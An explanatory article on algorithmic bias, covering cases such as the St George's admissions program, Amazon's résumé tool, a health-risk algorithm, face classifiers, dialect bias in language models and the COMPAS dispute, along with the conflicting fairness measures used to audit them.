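# Algorithmic bias by race, gender and class, and the claim that AI is apolitical

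## What algorithmic bias means and what it means to call AI apolitical

Algorithmic bias occurs when automated systems treat groups of people unequally, or produce unequal results for them, along lines such as race, sex or class. These systems help decide who gets a job interview, what a loan costs and which adverts or posts appear on a screen. Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, dates the subject as a full academic field to the late 1990s and credits press investigations in the following decades with bringing it to the public. People also disagree about whether software can be political at all. Some hold that a program is only mathematics applied to data and is therefore neutral, or apolitical.

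One of the earliest documented cases is also one of the clearest, because investigators could inspect the rule that the program followed.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first sorting of student applications. He wanted to save the assessors time and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, to give every applicant exactly the same evaluation. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, and adjusted the program until it chose the same way. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection. The school interviewed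 only about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so this first round strongly affected an applicant's chances.

The application form had no question about race. The program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and being classed as "non-Caucasian" counted against an applicant.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across this in November 1986, when he passed an office where an administrator was running the program. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter one half-completed application as male and Caucasian. It scored 19, low enough for an interview, but the same application scored 37 when entered as female and non-Caucasian, which meant rejection. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the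 school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law.

The Commission published its findings as *Medical school admissions* in February 1988. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name alone, and women lost 3 points on average. Together these make up the 18-point gap Collier had seen on the screen. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. IEEE Spectrum puts the yearly applications at 2,500, and *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) describes the 60 as non-Caucasian candidates in a single year, so the number is best read as a rough ceiling. The school held about 500 interviews a year, so the program may have denied one applicant an interview for every eight interviews that took place.

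The Commission concluded that the school had broken the law. Four days after the report came out, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to Hansard's *St George's medical school* (1988). The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had turned down.

### Models, training data, scores and cut-offs

In this field, a model is a rule that turns facts about a person or thing into a prediction. A person or another program works out the rule from past examples, called training data. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter. The developer starts with a million old emails, 60% of which people have labelled as spam. Software then searches for features that tend to go with the label, such as the message's length, spelling errors or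 sender, and the resulting model uses those features to sort new mail.

At St George's, several years of applications with the selectors' decisions attached served the same purpose as the labelled emails. Franglen studied those decisions and set the weights by hand, so "training" is partly an analogy in his case. Machine learning sets the weights automatically. Anyone looking for bias today may therefore be looking for a penalty that nobody wrote, whereas Franglen had to type in his penalty for non-Caucasian applicants.

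The target variable is the recorded outcome that a model predicts. At St George's it was the selection panel's grading of the form. It was not success in medical exams, or skill as a doctor, and nothing in the program's 90–95% correlation with the panel bore on those. (A poorly chosen target is one of the main ways for bias to enter a system, along with proxies, which are permitted facts, such as a surname, that partly reveal a trait like race.)

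The model scores each applicant, and a cut-off turns the scores into decisions. Collier's account places the St George's cut-off somewhere between 19 and 37. Suppose it was 30, with anyone scoring higher refused an interview, and consider three women with non-European names who each received the full 18-point penalty. The first would otherwise have scored 10, so she scores 28 and still gets an interview. The second would have scored 19, but now scores 37 and is refused. The third would have scored 35 and been refused anyway. The penalty changes the decision only for applicants close enough to the cut-off, which helps to explain how a program that marked down every woman and every non-Caucasian applicant could deny interviews to about 60 people a year rather than several hundred.

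### Two senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias means systematic error, where estimates keep missing in the same direction rather than scattering evenly around the truth. The term implies no moral judgment. The philosopher Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, contrasts this with "bias of moral import", Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 phrase for unfair discrimination. On their definition, a system discriminates unfairly when it denies someone an opportunity or a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. The legal definition is narrower and covers unjustified disadvantage tied to a protected attribute, meaning a trait such as race or sex that the law forbids using as the basis for certain decisions.

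Birhane's definition of algorithmic bias covers both "unjust" and "inaccurate" results, and people in this debate often shift from one sense to the other. A result can be either one without being the other.

The St George's program showed moral bias but little sign of statistical bias. It predicted the selection panel's gradings well. If the panel had marked down women and minority applicants as much as the program did, the program's predictions for those groups were not systematically higher or lower than the panel's gradings. Lowry and Macpherson wrote in 1988 that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

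Conversely, a systematic error can give nobody grounds for complaint. If a program predicts every applicant's first-year exam mark five points too high, the ranking stays the same, and a school that interviews the top quarter will interview the same people.

Sometimes a systematic error affects one group and harms its members. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a simulation of college admissions using data from a nationally representative sample of teenagers. A model with no access to race applied one formula to everyone and misranked Black applicants, because test scores and other high-school measures relate to college grades differently for Black and white students. When the model included race, the simulated college could admit a substantially larger share of Black students at the same average grade.

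### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law separates two forms of discrimination, and European law has a counterpart for each.

Disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The St George's program is a clear example, since changing only the sex and race entries on a form moved the score by 18 points. Disparate treatment does not require hostility. An employer who turns women away to save on maternity cover has treated them differently because of their sex.

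Such treatment is usually much harder to establish. In a chapter of *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks, 1993), John Wrench pointed out that nobody can observe what goes on in a human selector's head, and that admission statistics alone cannot show whether prejudice caused a gap. He cited St George's as one of the rare cases where proof was possible. The panel had presumably been discriminating for years before Franglen expressed its habits as numbers.

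Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a rule that looks the same for everyone burdens one group more without adequate justification. Stinson describes a case from the Toronto area, where school boards assigned children to online classes alphabetically in the 2020/2021 school year. The boards were late in hiring enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited longest. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks after everyone else. Stinson calculates from US census data that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identify as white.

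A neutral rule such as alphabetical order can separate people by race without harming them. Stinson once supervised an exam in the room for the last alphabetical section of a large mathematics course, where all but one of about 80 students with surnames starting with Z were Asian. The room had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others, so the sorting disadvantaged no one. Whether a rule like this is unlawful depends on how large a burden it imposes and the reasons for it. In US employment law, an employer can defend a rule by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. Under EU law, the rule must be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

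### The impact ratio

A common first check for disparate impact compares selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision. Say an employer invites 60 of 100 men to interview and 42 of 100 women, which gives rates of 0.60 and 0.42. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for employment decisions under which a ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny. This employer's ratio is below 0.8, and would have been exactly 0.8 if it had invited 48 women.

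A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination. It may be due to chance, especially when numbers are small. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer picks six men and four women, the ratio is 0.67, but picking one more woman would raise it to 0.83. A low ratio may also come from combining decisions that different people made. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) discusses a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where 8,442 men and 4,321 women had applied. The overall figures suggested bias against women. When the researchers looked at each department separately, the bias they found was against men, because women had applied more often to the departments that turned most people away.

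A healthy impact ratio does not rule out bias either. Students with non-European names made up 12% of the student body at St George's, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so by headcount St George's looked like one of the better schools in London. Younge explains that many minority applicants whom the program had marked down got good exam results and were admitted anyway through clearing, the late round in which universities fill leftover places. Clearing accounted for 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants and 11% of its Caucasian ones. The school could not have calculated an impact ratio by race, because the application form did not record the race of those it rejected. The Commission recommended adding a question about race.

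*Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, argues that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and warns against treating a passed test as proof that a system is fair.

### Three senses of "neutral"

People who call a system neutral may mean any of three things, and St George's supplies an example of each.

Being neutral in procedure means applying the same rule to everyone. Franglen wanted consistency, and his program scored every form with one formula, so identical forms got identical scores, which a panel of human readers could not guarantee. But the formula included penalties for sex and race, so it was not neutral if "the same rule for everyone" means a rule that ignores those traits.

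A system is neutral in aim if its maker does not intend it to favour a side. The Commission, as quoted by Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, described Franglen's aim as "to remove any inconsistencies in the selection". That stated aim favours nobody, but Franglen's knowledge of the weights makes his neutrality less clear. He deliberately included the penalties because he needed them to copy the selectors, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal he answered, by Collier's account, "It used to be worse".

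Neutral in effect means that no side ends up better or worse off as a result, and whether the program was neutral in this sense depends on what it is compared with. It kept up to 60 people a year from getting an interview compared with a selection that ignored race and sex, but it changed very little compared with the panel it replaced.

People who call AI "apolitical" usually mean one or more of these claims, but seldom specify which. In June 2020 a program for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased", and attributed the result to training photographs of mainly white people. He thus defended the learning procedure but left open that the finished product could have unequal effects. Stinson sums up a more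 sweeping argument, common in replies to critics: "Algorithms are math, and math is objective, therefore algorithms are morally neutral". This argument also covers aim and effect. IEEE Spectrum reports an earlier example of this attitude at St George's, where many staff regarded the admissions program as beyond question and did not ask how it told one applicant from another.

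## How a system that is never told race, sex or class still sorts by them

Most systems that critics now accuse of bias contain no explicit penalty like the one at St George's, and many never receive a person's race, sex or class. Their results can still differ by group, for several reasons.

In 1996 Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds by origin. As Birhane summarises them, pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from the constraints of the technology, and emergent bias from how people use a finished system. The St George's program copied its selectors' habits, so its bias was pre-existing. Many cases involve more than one kind.

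### Past decisions as the target: Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the project for Reuters, citing five people familiar with it. The team, about a dozen people in Edinburgh, built 500 models, each for a particular job and location. The models picked out some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. They were trained on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

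By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

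A shortage of women in the data does not produce such a penalty by itself. If the few women who applied had done as well as the men on the outcome the models predicted, the models would have had no basis for lowering a score because of the word "women's". Dastin does not state what that outcome was. If it was whether Amazon had hired the applicant, then résumés with the word must have led to fewer hires than similar ones without it. If the models instead looked for résumés resembling those of existing engineers, the rarity of the word would have been enough. Goodman favours the second explanation in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, and thinks such a tool is almost bound to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. On either reading, the models judged candidates by Amazon's past recruitment and not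 by how well anyone did the job.

Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still find other ways of sorting candidates that might be discriminatory. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The models also often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is therefore good evidence of how a penalty can arise without anyone programming it, but not of how many women lost jobs.

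### What an address gives away

An example with invented numbers shows why deleting a few words did little to reassure Amazon. A firm has had 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups could be two races or two social classes. They were equally qualified, but the firm hired 60% of A and 30% of B. In group A, 80% live in the north of town, compared with 20% in group B. Within each group, northerners and southerners were equally likely to be hired, so recruiters paid no attention to addresses.

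The firm now trains a model to predict hiring from address alone.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Group A, hired | 480 | 120 |
| Group B, applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Group B, hired | 60 | 240 |
| Both groups, hired out of 1,000 | 540 | 360 |
| Predicted chance of being hired | 54% | 36% |

If the firm selects everyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, it takes all the northerners and none of the southerners, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio was 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 under the old recruiters and is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 under the model, so the gap has widened even though the model was never given anyone's group.

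Because address is an imperfect guide to group, the predictions narrowed the old gap between A and B. The average predicted chance is 50.4% for members of A and 39.6% for members of B, a ratio of 0.79. The cut-off then widened the gap between north and south, whose predicted chances differed by 18 points, by passing everyone in one area and no one in the other. A model can therefore amplify the inequalities in its data as well as reproduce them.

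The model's procedure is neutral, since it gives any two people from the same part of town the same score. Its unintended sorting by group is also imperfect, because it accepts all 200 members of B who live in the north and refuses all 200 members of A who live in the south.

### Why deleting the attribute leaves the sorting in place

If the firm had included group membership in the data, the model would have predicted 60% for every member of A and 30% for every member of B, and the same cut-off would have selected all of A and none of B. Leaving it out therefore helped group B somewhat, but B still did worse than under the recruiters' own decisions, and the benefit shrinks as the firm adds more information.

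Suppose the application form also asks about hobbies, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B play a certain sport. Within each group, playing the sport has no connection with address or with being hired. The model now predicts a 58% chance of being hired for northerners who play the sport, 45% for people with only one of those features, and 32% for people with neither. Only northerners who play the sport pass the cut-off. They make up 64% of group A and 4% of group B, so the impact ratio drops to 0.06.

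Each extra proxy lets a model infer a person's group with more certainty, even if nobody intended it to. Amazon's models could draw on 50,000 terms. Deleting every term that correlates with sex would have left very little of a résumé, and some of those terms, such as the name of a college, may also help predict whether someone can do the work.

Researchers have also tried to delete gender stereotypes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that tend to appear near it. Birhane cites a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, which found that this mostly hid the bias rather than removing it. Deletion can even do harm, as in the college admissions simulation described earlier, where a model without access to race misranked Black applicants.

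### A target that misses the goal: health cost and health need

The Amazon and address examples both start from human decisions that favoured one group. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found a large racial gap in a system whose target variable was not a human judgement of anyone.

Many American health systems give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who receives them. Hospitals and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The researchers obtained the inputs, scores and later medical records for one leading product, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

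The software used one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but its makers had deliberately left out race. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme.

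At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the scores predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995.

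Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients struggle to get to a doctor, even when insured, because of transport, work or child care, and that lower trust and doctors' perceptions of Black patients also reduce the care they receive. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. The inequality was pre-existing, in Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, and it entered the system through the technical choice to predict cost, which most of the industry had also made.

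To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict, so no real model could match it. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, leaving out race. The Black share of the top-scoring group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. But the top-scoring patients in the last model accounted for less of the future spending than those in the first (12.1% against 16.5%), which matters to a hospital that mainly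 wants to save money.

Doctors made the final decision on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and found the same problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. Switching to a target that combined health with cost brought the excess down to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats this as a well-known case of "label bias", where "label" means the target variable. Obermeyer and colleagues point to similar problems in hiring and policing. Hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices,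 and policing software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch.

### Uneven data: faces

Even with the right target, a model may work badly for people who are rare in its training data. Developers usually tune a model to make as few errors as possible overall, and errors on a small group add little to the total. Lenders have a similar problem with applicants who have little credit history.

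*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. The test used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
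|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

MIT News gives error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for two of the systems on women with the darkest skin type, barely better than guessing. Skin colour alone does not explain the errors, because Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned women.

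A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, would not have known this. The standard test sets of the time were little help. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, a US government benchmark, so misclassifying 34.7% of them would add about 1.5 percentage points to a system's overall error on it.

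It is harder to establish whether uneven training data caused the gap, since none of the companies disclosed what they had trained on. Poor photographs do not fully explain it, because the South African pictures were of consistent quality and every one of Microsoft's errors on them was a darker-skinned woman. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) at IBM Research, part of one of the audited companies, looked for the cause in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They altered the skin tone in images and cropped out the hair, and found that neither skin tone nor hair length drove the gap. Make-up on the lips and eyes, however, strongly predicted a "female" label. This fits Buolamwini and Gebru's earlier suggestion that darker skin may go along with face shapes and gender presentation that were underrepresented in the training data. Uneven data remains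 the most likely explanation, but skin colour may have been only a marker for other features that were scarce in the data.

Publicity helped reduce these gaps. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that a follow-up audit in 2019 found the companies named in *Gender Shades* had substantially reduced their gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. *Saving Face* (2020) then found notably larger gaps at Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited for this task, than at Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had covered. Audits also found differences in simpler tasks, such as detecting a face in a picture. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) used degraded images and measured a relative error of 9.7% for darker skin and 8.5% for lighter skin. That gap is far smaller than the ones in *Gender Shades*, though among younger men there were 27 errors for darker-skinned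 subjects for every 20 for lighter-skinned ones. These audits are at least five years old, so they are weak evidence about products on sale today.

### Language as a cue: African American English

Text can reveal a writer's background as readily as a photograph can. African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, has its own consistent grammar. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how twelve language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, judged people who write in it.

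Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics, in which researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners about the speakers. They gave the models tweets in African American English and standard-English versions with the same meaning, then measured which words the models were likely to use to describe the writer. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race. The results were broadly the same in a second version of the experiment, which used tweets whose meanings did not match.

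The older models' strongest associations with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", adjectives that white American students had applied to Black people in studies from 1933 and 1951.

The models were also less likely to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as professor, psychologist or economist, and more likely to match them with cook, soldier or guard. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are evidence of an association in the models, not a forecast of verdicts. The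 researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, which showed that general hostility to non-standard writing does not explain the results.

When the prompts named African Americans openly, the same models described them much more favourably. Hofmann and colleagues traced part of this contrast to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Between GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, which had gone through this training, the favourability of the openly expressed stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The favourability of the stereotypes triggered by dialect, where race went unmentioned, moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be chance.

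The finding has held up in later models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in the dialect as less professional in tone and their writers as less hireable, although the difference in hireability was statistically significant in only 14.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet alone, the gaps in ratings nearly always favoured standard English but were mostly small to moderate. When the models rated both versions side by side, as a recruiter might with two candidates, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

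Stating the dialect in the prompt made the side-by-side gaps even larger in two of the three models. The 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues named a race rather than a dialect, so the two experiments differ, though Kondapally and colleagues present their result as contradicting the earlier one. A model may well have been trained to speak politely about African Americans without being trained to judge their English. Training one model to give both versions of a tweet the same score, in an attempt to remove the bias, shrank the gaps for some traits and widened them for others.

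Scarce data may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training sets, partly because automatic filters for quality and offensive language remove it disproportionately. It also cites evidence that reward models, the programs that replace human raters during training, tend to score text in the dialect lower.

### Feedback: when decisions become data

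*Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) uses the term "feedback bias" for disparities that reinforce themselves because a model's outputs influence its future inputs. Friedman and Nissenbaum would class this as emergent bias, since it arises only once the system is in use.

Suppose the firm in the address example follows the model for a year and then retrains it on that year's decisions. Every northerner got a job and no southerner did, so the new model predicts 100% for the north and 0% for the south. Under the first model, if the firm ran short of staff, it could have lowered its cut-off to 30% and started hiring southerners, whose predicted chance was 36%. Under the retrained model, any cut-off above zero would exclude them.

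Changing the target from hiring to job performance would not fix this. The firm has performance records only for people it employed, and all its recent hires live in the north. Southerners are just as capable, but the firm will collect no evidence of this unless it hires some of them regardless of their scores. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar process in which data collection misses disadvantaged people who were excluded in the past, and decisions based on that data continue the exclusion while appearing objective.

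If police use forecasts of recorded crime to decide where officers patrol, the officers will record more crime in those places, and the next forecast for them will be higher. Advertising platforms can create a similar loop when they show an advert mainly to the people they expect to click on it.

A loop of this kind occurs only when the decision controls what the organisation observes. The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study recorded patients' illnesses whether or not the software had selected those patients, so its records contained evidence of the software's mistake.

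### Why measuring the gap requires the attribute

Checking for such a mistake requires data on group membership as well as outcomes. If the firm in the address example had not recorded which applicants belonged to group A or B, it could see that it hired northerners and turned away southerners, but it could not calculate the selection rates of 80% and 20% or the impact ratio of 0.25. The firm could truthfully report that its model used no protected attribute, but it could not find out how the model affected group B.

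St George's was in this position. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could compare Black and white patients because the hospital's records included patients' self-reported race. Buolamwini and Gebru had to label more than a thousand faces by skin type before they could calculate an error rate for darker-skinned women. They also point out that nobody can measure how well software detects skin cancer on different skin unless the photographs are labelled by skin colour.

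An organisation can leave an attribute out of a model and still keep it to check the results. The revised health software did not use race to make its predictions, but the manufacturer needed to know patients' race to calculate that the excess of untreated need had fallen by 84%.

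## Measures of fairness and why they conflict

An organisation that records group membership still has to decide what to compare. The audits described so far used different measures. An impact ratio compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. Buolamwini and Gebru compared error rates, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, and it nearly always will when groups have different base rates, meaning that the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in the other.

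### Three measures and the complaints they answer

A lender might use a model to flag applicants as likely to default, then refuse those applicants and lend to everyone else. If the lender knew who would repay a loan, each applicant would fall into one of four categories.

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Approved | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

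Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, require the lender to approve the same share of each group:

selection rate = (FN + TN) ÷ (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, addresses the complaint that one group gets fewer loans. The lender can check it without knowing who would have defaulted. But a model that predicted every default perfectly would fail the test if default rates differed between the groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the measure well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

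Equal error rates require two quantities to match across groups:

false positive rate (FPR) = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

false negative rate (FNR) = FN ÷ (FN + TP)

In lending, the false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom the lender refuses, and the false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves. A reliable borrower who is refused has grounds to complain if reliable borrowers in another group were less likely to be refused.

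Calibration requires people with the same score to default equally often, whatever their group:

P(default | score s, group A) = P(default | score s, group B), for every score s

A stricter version also requires the score to match that frequency, so that 30% of people who score 0.3 go on to default. Calibration addresses the complaint that a score exaggerates one group's risk. If only 20% of the people in group A who score 0.3 go on to default, the lender is treating them as riskier than they are.

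For a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent of calibration is an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome:

PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

The false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers who are refused. It is easily confused with 1 − PPV, the share of refused borrowers who would have repaid, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as 1 − PPV. One group can have a higher false positive rate than another but a lower 1 − PPV.

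### The COMPAS dispute

Measures of fairness conflicted in a dispute that began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused a program called COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. It uses a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, friends' and relatives' offences, work and housing, but does not ask about race. American courts use the scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

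ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, kept only those assessed before trial, and searched public records for a new arrest within two years. They counted people as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk. The figures below are based on ProPublica's counts.

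| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (scored low risk) | 41% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

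Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, rejected the charge of bias in a report and a public statement, *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a flag predicted a new arrest about equally well for both races, as the last row of the table shows. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also defended the program in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They checked calibration and found that Black and white defendants with the same score were later arrested at about the same rate. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was judging the tool from the position of its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

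Northpointe also objected that a cut-off score of 5 was too low and that the reporters had ignored base rates. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters replied that a higher cut-off widened the disparity. When they counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. As for base rates, a Black defendant was still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than a white defendant of the same age and sex with a similar criminal record and the same later behaviour.

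*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake does not settle the dispute. It also distorts the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were ProPublica's main evidence.

### Why both sides could be right

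Chouldechova showed that the two findings go together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who will have the outcome is pN, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

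FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Consider the lender again, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. Half of group A would default and a fifth of group B:

Group A: (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

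Counting 1,000 applicants in each group gives the same result.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
| PPV | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| FPR | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 80% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, even though flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups and the model flags the same share of defaulters in each. The impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.63, so the model also fails on selection rates.

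The formula also weakens another of ProPublica's arguments. The reporters calculated a likelihood ratio, (1 − FNR) ÷ FPR, which they described as useful for judging a test independently of base rates. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and they inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in their own data, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. When two groups have the same PPV, the group with the higher base rate must have the lower likelihood ratio, so a gap in the ratio adds little to what the error rates had already shown.

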